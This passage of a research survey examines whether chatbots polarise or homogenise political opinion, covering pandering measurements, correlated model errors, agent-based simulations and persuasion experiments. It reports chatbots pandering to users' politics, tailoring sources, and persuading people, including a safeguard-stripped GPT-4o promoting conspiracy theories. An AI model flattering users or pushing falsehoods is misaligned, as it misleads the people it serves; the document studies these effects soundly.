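The last row on the Financial Times side has drawn the most criticism. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's response. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that the study cited for the 20% figure used chatbots that researchers had set up to persuade people. LSE, one of the institutions behind that study, reports that some of the models had extra training in persuasion, which made them up to 51% more convincing. Rosen-Birch also doubts that a conversation between two language models can represent one between a chatbot and a person.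 A reader commenting under Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) complains that the article uses terms such as "polarising" and "elites" without defining them properly.

The objection to the 20% weight affects the size of the result but not its direction, since any weight between 0 and 1 moves users the same way. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes movement that nobody observed. When Hewitt and colleagues had real people talk to chatbots, the gap between the parties did not shrink. Rosen-Birch's claim that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is weaker, because half of the simulated users had political personas, and Burn-Murdoch reported that hardliners moved towards the centre even when the chatbot knew their leanings.

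The 60–90% figure also has problems. The simulated user is instructed to persuade, and it also judges whether it succeeded. Some of its claims are easy to accept. The far-right persona argues that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal argues that medical professionals should judge vaccine safety. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself. In their analysis of Grok, Bisbee and colleagues treat agreement rates above 50% as evidence of pandering, but a neutral chatbot wouldn't necessarily agree half the time.

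The better evidence comes from asking the chatbots identically worded questions at the end of every session. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 election, ChatGPT said no without hedging in more than 85% of sessions with a centrist or liberal persona, but in only about 60–70% of sessions with the far-right one. The hedged answers typically acknowledged "concerns" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whichever persona it had talked to. So ChatGPT pandered more when the question left more room for hedging.

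The chatbots also recommended different sources to different users. Grok made 98% of its recommendations of Naomi Klein, a left-wing author, to the most left-wing persona. Such tailoring could divide people by what they read even if the chatbot's own statements hardly varied from user to user.

Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper limit, because real users express their politics less clearly than the personas did. They then looked for the same tendency in WildChat, the real conversations that Qiu and colleagues had searched for signs of lock-in. In 7,674 political conversations, they scored whether the user and ChatGPT each used conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant", or liberal ones, such as "undocumented worker". When one user scored a point higher than another, ChatGPT's replies to that user scored 0.32 points higher on average. ChatGPT was therefore partly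 echoing its users' vocabulary, though its replies can repeat someone's words without supporting their conclusion.

### How both findings can be true

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's position on a proposition from its acceptance of a user's argument. For example, a model may accept that a tax would burden small firms and still support the tax. A simulated user eager to win could count that concession as a victory, whereas the Financial Times formula would use the model's continued support for the tax.

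In nearly 150,000 five-turn debates with four openly available models, Elbouanani and colleagues found that the models accepted users' arguments more readily as the conversation went on. The models also accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. Further training on articles from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from the maker of Grok, or on Wikipedia's articles about the same subjects could largely erase this difference or reverse it. A developer therefore can't rely on test results from a model's previous version.

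A chatbot can pander to people and still bring their views closer together. Suppose that a conservative stands at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a progressive at 1. The chatbot panders by answering the same question at 7 for the conservative and at 4 for the progressive. If both people move 20% of the way towards the answer they get, they end up at 8.6 and 1.6, and the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 7. If the chatbot had given both of them an answer at 5, the gap would have shrunk to 6.4.

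In general, if both groups move the same fraction w towards the answers they receive,

new gap = (1 − w) × gap between users + w × gap between the AI's answers

The users' views converge whenever the AI's answers to them are closer together than those views are. Pandering slows the convergence, and it pushes users apart only if the answers are further apart than the users' views were to begin with. The Financial Times method was likely to find that hardliners moved towards the middle, because for someone already at 10, the end of the scale, any answer short of complete agreement counts as moderating.

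Before release, a developer could use the same scale to measure how far apart a model's answers to two groups of users are and how far apart the groups' own views are. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, GPT-5 scored −1.07 on a political questionnaire when the prompt gave no identity and +0.47 for a self-declared conservative Republican, a gap of about 1.5 points on a scale from −2 to +2. If people take the answers at face value, two groups further apart than that would converge, and two closer groups would move apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants discounted the flattery, so they apparently did not take the answers at face value.

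The length of the conversation also matters. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews expects chatbots to bring people's views of reality closer together because most people ask a question with little context and get much the same answer as everyone else. His main doubt is sycophancy, which he suspects affects a minority of users after they have given the chatbot a lot of context. Bisbee and colleagues gave the chatbot that much context in every conversation, while the Financial Times included many users with no background. To measure how much of the difference between their results comes from conversation length, researchers could run the same personas through a single question and then a long argument, and have an independent judge score the chatbot's position each time.

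### Errors that models share

If competing models made different mistakes, people who used different ones would still bring some variety to a discussion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether models' mistakes differ, using forecasts, which can be checked against what happened. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

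The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. The correlations for the other two pairs of models were about 0.74 and 0.75, and the average across all three pairs was 0.77. The questions were resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. When Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, the average correlation barely changed, at 0.78.

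A short calculation shows what 0.77 means for someone who averages several models. If k sources have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has the correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k

For independent sources it would be σ² divided by their number. The number of independent sources that would do equally well is therefore

effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

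For the three models, this is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of such models grows. He cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1 independent forecasters.

However, the correlation overstates how similarly the models reason, because all three face the same unpredictable outcomes. For example, two models forecasting coin tosses might each answer 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, because each toss makes both wrong in the same direction. The figure of 1.2 is still a correct measure of how little a user gains by averaging the models' forecasts. To show that the models share faulty reasoning, Spiro would need to compare them with human forecasters on the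 same questions. His stronger evidence for a shared bias is that all three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro then looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecast just before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had moved towards the models' forecasts (r = 0.20, p = 0.007), but both could have been moving towards the truth as news came in. After Spiro controlled for the eventual outcome, the community had moved an estimated 2.3% of the way towards the models, not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

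This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The test had 23% statistical power, so it would detect a true effect as large as the estimate less than one time in four. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but by his own figures, reaching the usual 80% power would take around 1,300. The 95% confidence interval, −2.7% to 7.3%, includes both no effect and the 5% pull that, in the previous section, removed most of the variance when repeated over ten rounds.

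The timing and the participants also made an effect hard to find. Spiro generated the models' forecasts in 2025, while anyone who consulted ChatGPT in early 2023 was using a much older model. The second forecast could also come as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch. Metaculus users had little reason to defer to the models, since the community's average squared error was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models.

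In a third test, Spiro compared the topics on which people and models were most biased. Before ChatGPT's release the patterns were very similar (r = 0.87), which suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but each figure comes from only five categories of question, and the change was far from statistically significant (p = 0.92). If the models did inherit the bias, comparing human errors before and after their release could miss the harm that most worries Spiro, that AI confirms mistakes people would otherwise have corrected.

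### From answers to exposure

These methods can estimate what a population would be exposed to only if the mix of users is known or assumed. Suppose a model gives Democratic-leaning answers to 75% of questions from people who reveal nothing about themselves and to 25% of questions from people who say they are conservative. If 2% of users say they are conservative, 74% of all answers lean Democratic. If 40% do, the figure falls to 55%, even though the model and its test results are the same.

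Users may rarely tell a chatbot their politics. Among several hundred thousand WildChat conversations, Bisbee and colleagues found only 3 users who explicitly called themselves conservative and 39 who called themselves liberal. WildChat's users are not typical, and a chatbot can infer much about politics from vocabulary. Still, test prompts that open with "As a conservative Republican" probably represent a small share of real use. The developer's records from the previous version would give a better estimate of who uses the chatbot and what they ask, at least until the new version attracts different people or questions.

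Exposure is also a poor guide to what people accept. Spiro needed human forecasts to investigate that, and the results were inconclusive even with 179 questions. Nor can researchers tell from a model's answers what its users will pass on to others. Even if a model offers more than 2,600 effective claims about a topic, public discussion could become narrower if its users all remember and repeat the same five.

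## Simulations with populations of AI agents

Unlike those tests, simulated populations include simulated people who react to an answer and talk about it afterwards, and they don't involve any real users. Researchers get a language model to play dozens or hundreds of characters, let the characters read and answer one another's messages, and track how their opinions change. Researchers usually call this generative agent-based modelling, and the characters are the "agents".

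AI agents have an advantage over equations because they can respond to wording. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) showed agents a post in favour of remote work. Agents who disagreed moved towards the author's position by an average of 0.23 on a scale from −1 to +1, but by only 0.06 when the post also said that anyone who thought otherwise wasn't paying attention. The classic update rules would represent both posts by the same number. Most of the doubts about simulations concern whether people would react as the agents did.

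### How a simulation works

*LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026) uses a fairly typical design to simulate how attitudes to immigration might develop after a large anti-immigration march in Dublin in April 2025.

1. **Personas.** Reji creates 100 agents: 45% centrists, 25% supporters of immigration, 20% far right, and 10% journalists and commentators. The proportions draw on Irish surveys and electoral research. Each agent has an attitude between −1 (strongly for immigration) and +1 (strongly against), and scores for traits such as openness and conformity.
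2. **Network.** Each agent has about six neighbours, most of them close by in the network and some chosen at random.
3. **Reading and memory.** On each simulated day, the program gives every agent the day's news and a summary of its last five posts.
4. **Posting.** A language model writes a post of up to 40 words in the agent's character.
5. **Scoring.** In a separate step, the model rates how strongly the post opposes immigration.
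6. **Updating.** A formula adjusts the agent's attitude, taking account of the news, the post and the neighbours' attitudes.
7. **Repetition.** The cycle runs for 15 days, and the program records the average attitude and the spread.

To study a chatbot instead of a protest, a researcher would add a shared assistant at the third step and compare the final spread with and without it.

Small design choices can determine the result of such a simulation. Reji's prompt tells agents to change their views gradually and never overnight, which partly sets how stubborn they are. If the program can't read a score, it records 0, so a technical failure looks like a moderate post. Many such failures could make opinions appear to converge when they hadn't.

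Designs also differ in what determines an agent's beliefs. Reji uses a formula, while Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues have the language model choose the agent's new opinion from 11 verbal labels. The second approach requires fewer assumptions about how people change their minds, but the modeller has to find out what rule the language model follows.

### From 25 agents to a million

The current wave of research began with *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues put 25 characters in a small virtual town and gave them memories and plans. The characters organized events and made new acquaintances. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) credits that paper with setting off the field's rapid growth. In 2024, Park and others built agents from interviews with about 1,000 people, and the OASIS system simulated Twitter and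 Reddit with up to a million agents.

Simulating a larger population can change the result as well as make it more precise. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* cites research in which interaction between agents strengthened or reversed their individual biases, or created new ones, and the outcome depended nonlinearly on group size. A result from 12 agents may therefore not hold for 1,000.

### Feeds, likes and recommendations

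Of the recent simulation studies, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) came closest to testing for belief homogenization. Usman and Williamson fixed the design and analysis in advance, then ran 448 simulations of 12 agents each. The agents debated questions of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-written content. In each of six rounds, they wrote a short post, stated their position and voted on other agents' posts. Some groups saw only the topic, while others also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes.

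The feed made the vocabulary of the agents' final posts more similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity rose by 0.008 with four small language models and by 0.011 with three somewhat larger ones. This is a small effect, and people can use the same words to argue for opposite conclusions. There was some sign that the feed also made agents on one side of the debate less likely to keep their position. With the small models, the share who still held it at the end fell by 3.9 percentage points. With the larger ones, it fell by 1.0 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

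The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the likes, because the control groups saw no posts from other agents, and any feed might have had the same effect. Usman and Williamson recommend that the next study add an unranked feed to separate the effect of the likes from the effect of seeing any feed. They also say that none of their figures is a prediction for people.

They also had trouble measuring the agents' positions. In an exploratory stage on misinformation, they had two language models label those positions. The models agreed on only 43.6% of the labels and disagreed about the direction of the effect, so Usman and Williamson declined to rank the remedies they had tried. A study using only one model to label positions would have produced a ranking with no sign of this disagreement.

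Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested how a platform's recommendations affect the spread of opinion among 100 agents with views on remote work. The platform recommended either new connections or posts by strangers, and it chose people either by shared contacts or by a score that also favoured similar opinions. All four combinations ended with a higher variance of opinion than a network without recommendations, by 0.05 to 0.12 on a baseline of 0.64. The highest possible variance on their scale is 1, with half the agents at each extreme.

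Part of the increase came from agents who received recommendations reading more posts. They needed only 113 steps on average to see as many posts as the others saw in 200. When the researchers compared the two groups after equal numbers of posts, the differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. Similarly, a new version of a chatbot might change opinions more because each conversation is more persuasive or because people talk to it more often, and a developer would respond differently to each cause.

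### Where is the chatbot?

Neither of these simulations contains an assistant that agents can consult, and simulations with one seem to be rare. Research in this field has mostly been about social media, so its simulations usually model feeds, followers and reposts. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) adds AI participants to discussions among agents modelled on Reddit users, but these participants argue for a fixed position, and the other agents don't ask them for advice.

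The clearest exception is a simulation that Qiu and colleagues ran alongside their theory of lock-in. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 agents with beliefs about contentious questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, a central AI reads all the agents' beliefs and broadcasts a combined statement, and the agents then revise their beliefs. This is the loop from their theorem, run in natural language. However, they instructed the agents to consult a "knowledge authority" and then update, so the simulation assumes much of the deference that a developer would want to measure.

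A more realistic version would let agents choose when to ask, give each a private conversation, and let them discuss the answers with friends. But language models would still act as both the user and the assistant, a problem that simulations of social media largely avoid. In Spiro's forecasting test, even models from competing companies made similar errors, and two copies of one model would presumably make even more similar ones. A simulated user would then seldom notice mistakes by the assistant that a person with different knowledge might catch. Or both would start from the same wrong answer, so a deference score would have no difference between their answers to measure.

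### Checking the agents against people

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 generative simulations of social behaviour to see how researchers had validated them. In 15, the only evidence of realism was a judgement that the agents' behaviour looked believable. In some studies a language model made that judgement. Most studies relied on a single run, even though the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

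About half the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but they often compared the wrong thing. If a simulation is about the effects of a ranking algorithm, researchers need to know whether agents share posts and follow accounts as real users do. Knowing that the posts are written like real posts doesn't help much. Larooij and Törnberg propose that, at a minimum, the check should fit the simulation's purpose, use data from humans and cover repeated runs.

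When simulated agents reproduce a well-known social pattern, it is weaker evidence that they behave like people than it seems, because language models were trained on social science research. Agents that form echo chambers, for example, may be reproducing a finding from published papers. Where researchers have compared agents with people in detail, the differences are often large. Larooij and Törnberg cite a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed early likes and dislikes more readily than humans do.

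Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, compared a small language model's replies with replies by real users of X that the model had not seen. With examples in the prompt, the sentiment of the model's English replies correlated at 0.39 with that of the real ones. Further training on users' past replies raised the correlation to 0.59. In German the figures were 0.07 and 0.25, though there was far less German data to train on. A developer who releases a chatbot worldwide could therefore have a passable simulation of its American users and a very poor one of its German users. Even the English result applies only to the most active users, since the researchers needed people with a long history of posts.

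#### Personas that exaggerate politics

Most simulations of political opinion turn survey answers into written personas. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested how this affects polarization. They built 500 agents from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and placed them on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated version of Twitter. They told an agent that it hated a group if the respondent had rated their warmth towards that group at 10 or less out of 100, and that it loved the group if the rating was 90 or more.

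The researchers then removed political statements in stages, first the loves and hates, then the party label, then the 2020 vote. The agents always kept their general ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the problems they considered most important.

The agents with full personas were too hostile even before they interacted. The gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other was about 15 points wider than in the survey. Removing the loves and hates from the personas made the gap match the survey, but the agents still described the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean until their party label was removed too.

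On the simulated platform, agents with full personas formed almost no connections across party lines. Agents whose personas left out the loves, hates and party labels formed many more, and the cross-party share approached the 21.5% that other researchers had found among US state legislators on Twitter. The platform and its algorithm were the same throughout. A researcher who had used only the full personas might have blamed the platform for segregation caused by a few sentences in the prompts.

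No version of the personas matched all the evidence. With all three layers removed, 46% of Democratic agents said they would follow a Republican, whereas 33% of liberals in a real network of politically engaged users followed conservatives. At that point, the agents also disliked the other party less than the survey respondents did. Tuning personas to match one result can therefore make another result wrong.

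Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the problem is salience. Surveys ask for opinions even on subjects that respondents never think about, and a persona turns each answer into a standing instruction. They tried to make politics less prominent by telling half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, but this made no difference to political polarization.

When a simulation is used to forecast a chatbot's effects, the simulated people's starting attitudes matter as much as their final ones. If simulated Democrats and Republicans start out 15 points more hostile to each other than real ones, an even-handed assistant has more hostility to remove. A developer could then report that a new model reduces affective polarization when it had only corrected the personas' exaggerated hostility.

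#### Agents that agree too easily

Homogenization is even harder to simulate, because agents may converge even without a chatbot's influence. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) describes earlier work by Chuang and colleagues, whose networks of agents moved towards consensus unless the researchers gave them confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. According to Reji's summary of the same work, the language model tended to give accurate information whatever character it was playing.

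*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) measured how open agents were to influence in five-agent discussions. Their average susceptibility to the group was over 80% for every language model tested, which corresponds to a stubbornness below 0.2 in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In the earlier example, two people with a stubbornness of 0.3 began 10 points apart and ended about 5.2 points apart. With a stubbornness below 0.2, they would end up less than 3.9 points apart.

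Agents do not always converge, however. In the recommendation study, they moved towards the extremes even without recommendations. In separate tests of single exchanges, an agent who read a post from the other side moved further towards its own side in 27–40% of cases, depending on the language model. None of the averaging rules can produce this. Averaged over all combinations of opinions, DeepSeek's agents also shifted slightly against remote work with each post, while GPT-4.1 mini's shifted slightly in favour. A forecast of the final average opinion could therefore depend on which company's model simulated the public.

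Either tendency would spoil a test of how a chatbot affects the variety of opinion. If the agents would nearly agree by the end even without the chatbot, it has hardly any variety left to remove and will look harmless. If they move quickly to extreme views, a chatbot that moderates them will look like it reduces polarization, but real users may not be polarized in the first place.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes updating each agent's belief with a fixed rule based on Bayes' theorem, while the language model still writes and interprets messages. This makes the agents predictable and lets a researcher set how stubborn they are. It also brings back the main weakness of the equations, because the researcher has to know how stubborn real people are.

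### One persona, written as prose and as a list

Changes that look cosmetic can also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this first in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other earns none.

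The agents, run by GPT-5.2, all had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. When the researchers wrote the persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, two agents playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often. In a related test against an opponent that always cooperated, agents with a persona in the form of a table earned 2 points more per round than those with a paragraph. That is the full difference between always defecting and always cooperating, so the change in layout had switched the agents from cooperating to defecting.

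The same change of format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format did not matter.

These figures are about cooperation in a game, and polarization was less sensitive. In the second test, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation read and replied to posts for 15 rounds. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 54.2% to 56.8%. The length of the agents' memory made no significant difference. The starting network mattered more. When like-minded agents started with slightly fewer connections to one another, the share was only 46.2%. Most interactions then crossed between camps, which reversed the conclusion about whether an echo chamber had formed.

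Ye and colleagues point out that this last result is not necessarily a fault. Real networks differ in how like-minded they are, and an echo chamber might well form in one and not in another. Researchers should therefore limit the claim to networks of a certain kind. The same reasoning does not apply when the result depends on bullet points, which correspond to nothing in society. Ye and colleagues also kept the agents' opinions fixed, so the test covers who talks to whom but does not show whether changes in opinion are equally sensitive.

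They turn this distinction into an audit called TRAILS. Researchers state their claim, vary the features of the simulation that could affect it, and report which results still hold. Stronger claims require them to vary more features. Policy advice needs the strictest audit, and a forecast used to decide whether to release a chatbot would surely belong in that category.

Larooij and Törnberg estimate that one run of a simple simulation with 100 agents cost $5 in June 2025 with a very cheap model, or $100 with a better one. An audit that tests every combination of ten values for two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs. Larooij and Törnberg put the cost with the better model at half a million dollars, but 1,000 runs at $100 come to $100,000. Either sum would strain a university department, though a company about to release a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people could easily afford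 it.

Ye and colleagues accept that all empirical methods, including experiments with people, are sensitive to their design. But they argue that other fields have developed routine ways to deal with this, while simulation with language models has not.

### Evidence that simulations can work

*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence in favour. The researchers reconstructed two real Twitter networks, one of about 700 people discussing COVID-19 and one of about 500 discussing the 2020 US election. Each person had a digital twin, an agent with that user's style, emotions, activity, stubbornness and position in the network. The researchers set up the twins using the first 70% of the period, then simulated the remaining 30% to test how well the simulation predicted each user's opinion.

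The table gives the average error on a scale from −1 to +1. The classical models include DeGroot, Friedkin–Johnsen and two bounded-confidence models.

| | COVID-19 | US election |
|---|---|---|
| Complete simulation | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| Without neighbours' opinions and posts | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| Without memory | 0.265 | 0.216 |
| Without the users' personal attributes | 0.380 | 0.299 |
| Best classical model | 0.309 | 0.312 |

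The complete simulation had less than half the error of the best classical model. It was also about twice as accurate on the variance of opinion, the measure that matters for homogenization. Its advantage on the overall shape of the distribution was small and uncertain.

The other rows suggest that most of the accuracy came from the detailed data about each user. Agents who heard nothing from anyone still beat every classical model, so much of the improvement did not come from social influence. Without the users' personal attributes, the simulation did worse than the best classical model on COVID-19 and only slightly better on the election. A developer might have such detailed data for existing users, but not for the people a new version attracts.

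The test may also have been too easy. "Opinion" here means whether a user's tweets were positive or negative in tone, so an angry defence of vaccines could count as opposition. The events took place in 2020, and the language model, Mistral-7B, came out in 2023, so it may have learned from its training data how those debates went. Berjawi and colleagues also chose the best settings, for both their own simulation and its rivals, by looking at the period they were predicting. This probably made little difference, since their simulation had a lower error than the best classical model at every setting they report. A fairer test would use events from after the language model's training ended.

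Language models have also predicted the results of survey experiments well, without simulating any interaction. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt and co-authors asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 such experiments in the United States. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85. Jessica Hullman, reviewing this kind of work on a statistics blog, notes that high correlations also appear for studies that could not have been in the training data.

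A high correlation does not guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size. If every prediction were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. Hullman also observes that most such tests concern average effects in representative American samples. Simulated people tend to be less varied and more stereotyped than real ones, and the results are worse for particular groups. Homogenization and polarization concern variety and differences between groups, so a language model could predict average persuasion well and still predict either one poorly. The newer comparison by Michailidis and colleagues is consistent with this, since their full personas overstated the distance between the parties before any simulation had begun.

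Hullman also doubts that simulations will be reliable in new situations. A language model may be good at filling in missing answers to a familiar questionnaire, but nobody has data on how people respond to a chatbot that doesn't exist yet. The problem is more serious the more a new version differs from existing ones. Simulations should be able to predict how people would respond to a slightly more concise chatbot, but they might not if it remembers years of conversations and raises topics unprompted.

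### Could simulations at least rank the risks?

A more modest proposal is to use simulations for comparisons. A developer with three candidate versions only needs to know which would narrow opinion most, not the exact size of each effect. The ranking will still be right if the agents exaggerate every effect by the same proportion.

Existing results support this for large contrasts. In the study by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, recommendations generally led to more extreme opinions than no recommendations, across different networks, topics and language models. But which of the four recommendation methods produced the most extreme agents depended on the type of network. In one type, it was recommending connections to nearby agents with similar opinions, and in the other, it was recommending those agents' posts. The differences were only a few hundredths of a point. In the study by Usman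 and Williamson, four accounts pushing an argument had more influence than one when the simulation used small language models and less when it used larger ones, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Comparing two successive versions of a chatbot is probably more like these close comparisons than like comparing recommendations with no recommendations.

The errors also might not cancel out if the same company's model plays both the public and one of the candidate chatbots, because the agents may find that candidate unusually convincing. Larooij and Törnberg cite evidence that language models favour their own output when they act as judges. Repeating the comparison with several companies' models as the public would at least reveal the problem.

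Simulations can also suggest what to test on people. Larooij and Törnberg favour this use, and Hullman sees most promise in exploring theories and piloting studies. For example, researchers could check the finding about the dismissive sentence with a few hundred recruited users. If it held, the simulation would have helped a developer learn that a chatbot's tone affects how far people move towards its answers, even if all the simulated numbers were wrong.

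### Predictions before a release

Before relying on a simulation for a release decision, someone would have to show that it predicts the effects of a real release. Usman and Williamson fixed their plans in advance but studied agents, while Berjawi and colleagues studied real people but looked at events that were already over. A convincing validation would fix its plans in advance and test the predictions on real people.

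1. The developer names an outcome and a population, for example the variance and the party gap on 20 policy questions among people who receive the new version, compared with people who keep the old one.
2. Before anyone receives it, the developer publishes the prompts, the language models, the number of runs, and a predicted change with a range of uncertainty.
3. The developer repeats the simulation with other persona formats and other companies' models. If the direction of the effect changes, the honest forecast is that the direction is unknown.
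4. Independent researchers measure the outcome and compare it with the prediction.

Researchers should also compare the prediction with simpler ones, including a prediction of no change, which is hard to beat. In *DeliberationBench*, the gap between the parties hardly changed, so a prediction of zero change would have been almost exactly right. Expert opinion is another useful comparison, though perhaps easier to beat, since most of the researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed were wrong about the direction of sycophancy's effect.

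Developers can begin testing simulations against human data before a release. They could check whether a simulation reproduces the results of the eight-week field experiment described in the next section, as long as its language models had not already learned those results. A reader commenting on Hullman's post also suggests prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. Suppose that thousands of simulated users move 0.30 points towards a chatbot's answers on average. Researchers then recruit 500 real people, simulate each of them too, and find that the simulated versions move 0.10 points too far. The corrected estimate is 0.20, with a margin of error that reflects the size of the human sample. This method works for effects on individuals, but for effects that arise from people talking to one another, researchers would need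 a similarly large sample of whole populations, which they can't recruit.

One correct prediction would be weak evidence that a simulation works, because a simulation that guessed the direction of a change at random would be right half the time. Random guessing would get five predictions out of five right only about 3% of the time. Several outcomes from a single release do not count as separate successes, since the same people and events affect them all, and releases that produce no detectable change cannot show whether the simulation predicted the right direction. Building up a record could therefore take years, and it would apply only to one set of prompts and one language model simulating the public. The results from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek give little reason to assume that the simulation's successes would carry over if the developer replaced that model with a newer one.

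## Experiments with people who use chatbots

Experiments can recruit real people instead of simulating the public. Survey experiments are the kind that a developer could most easily run before a release. Participants answer questions online, do a randomly assigned task, and answer the questions again. In research on chatbots, the task is usually one conversation of ten minutes or less, so participants need only brief access to the new model.

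### What one conversation can do

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,000 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their results appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar experiments during election campaigns in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the effect may not carry over to real campaigns.

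*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger companion study in *Science*, collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to win the participant over to a particular position. In conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, the leading commercial models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations with two of these models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The disputed 20% weight in the Financial Times analysis is based on this study.

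Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared two versions of GPT-4o and found that the one from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, although they believe that the two are the same size. They estimate that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add only about 3.2 points. The GPT-4o comparison is the most useful result for a release decision, because an update that looks minor from outside can change persuasiveness a lot, and a survey experiment could detect the change before the update reaches the public.

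Survey experiments can also show whether a safeguard works. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for it or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when promoting the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when debunking it. When the researchers also told it to use only accurate arguments, promoting the theory raised belief by only about 4.6 points, while debunking it still lowered belief by 11.0. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

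In the same research, Costello and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. Promotion and debunking had similar average effects, but 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promotion group. A comparison of averages would miss that difference. They also had participants write mock social media posts. Debunking made the posts considerably more accurate, while promotion had little effect on them. If people behave this way on real platforms, a chatbot's corrections would spread further than its falsehoods, even though both change users' minds about equally on average.

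### How long the changes last

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which was instructed to strengthen their view on an issue such as housing or immigration, to weaken it, or to discuss something non-political. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the chatbot could strengthen those views.

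This fits with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that flattery didn't drive people apart, although someone who is already sure of a view has little room to become surer. It also gives a reason to measure how certain people are. If a person stays at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 but becomes less certain, the variance and party gap don't change, but that person may be easier to persuade next time.

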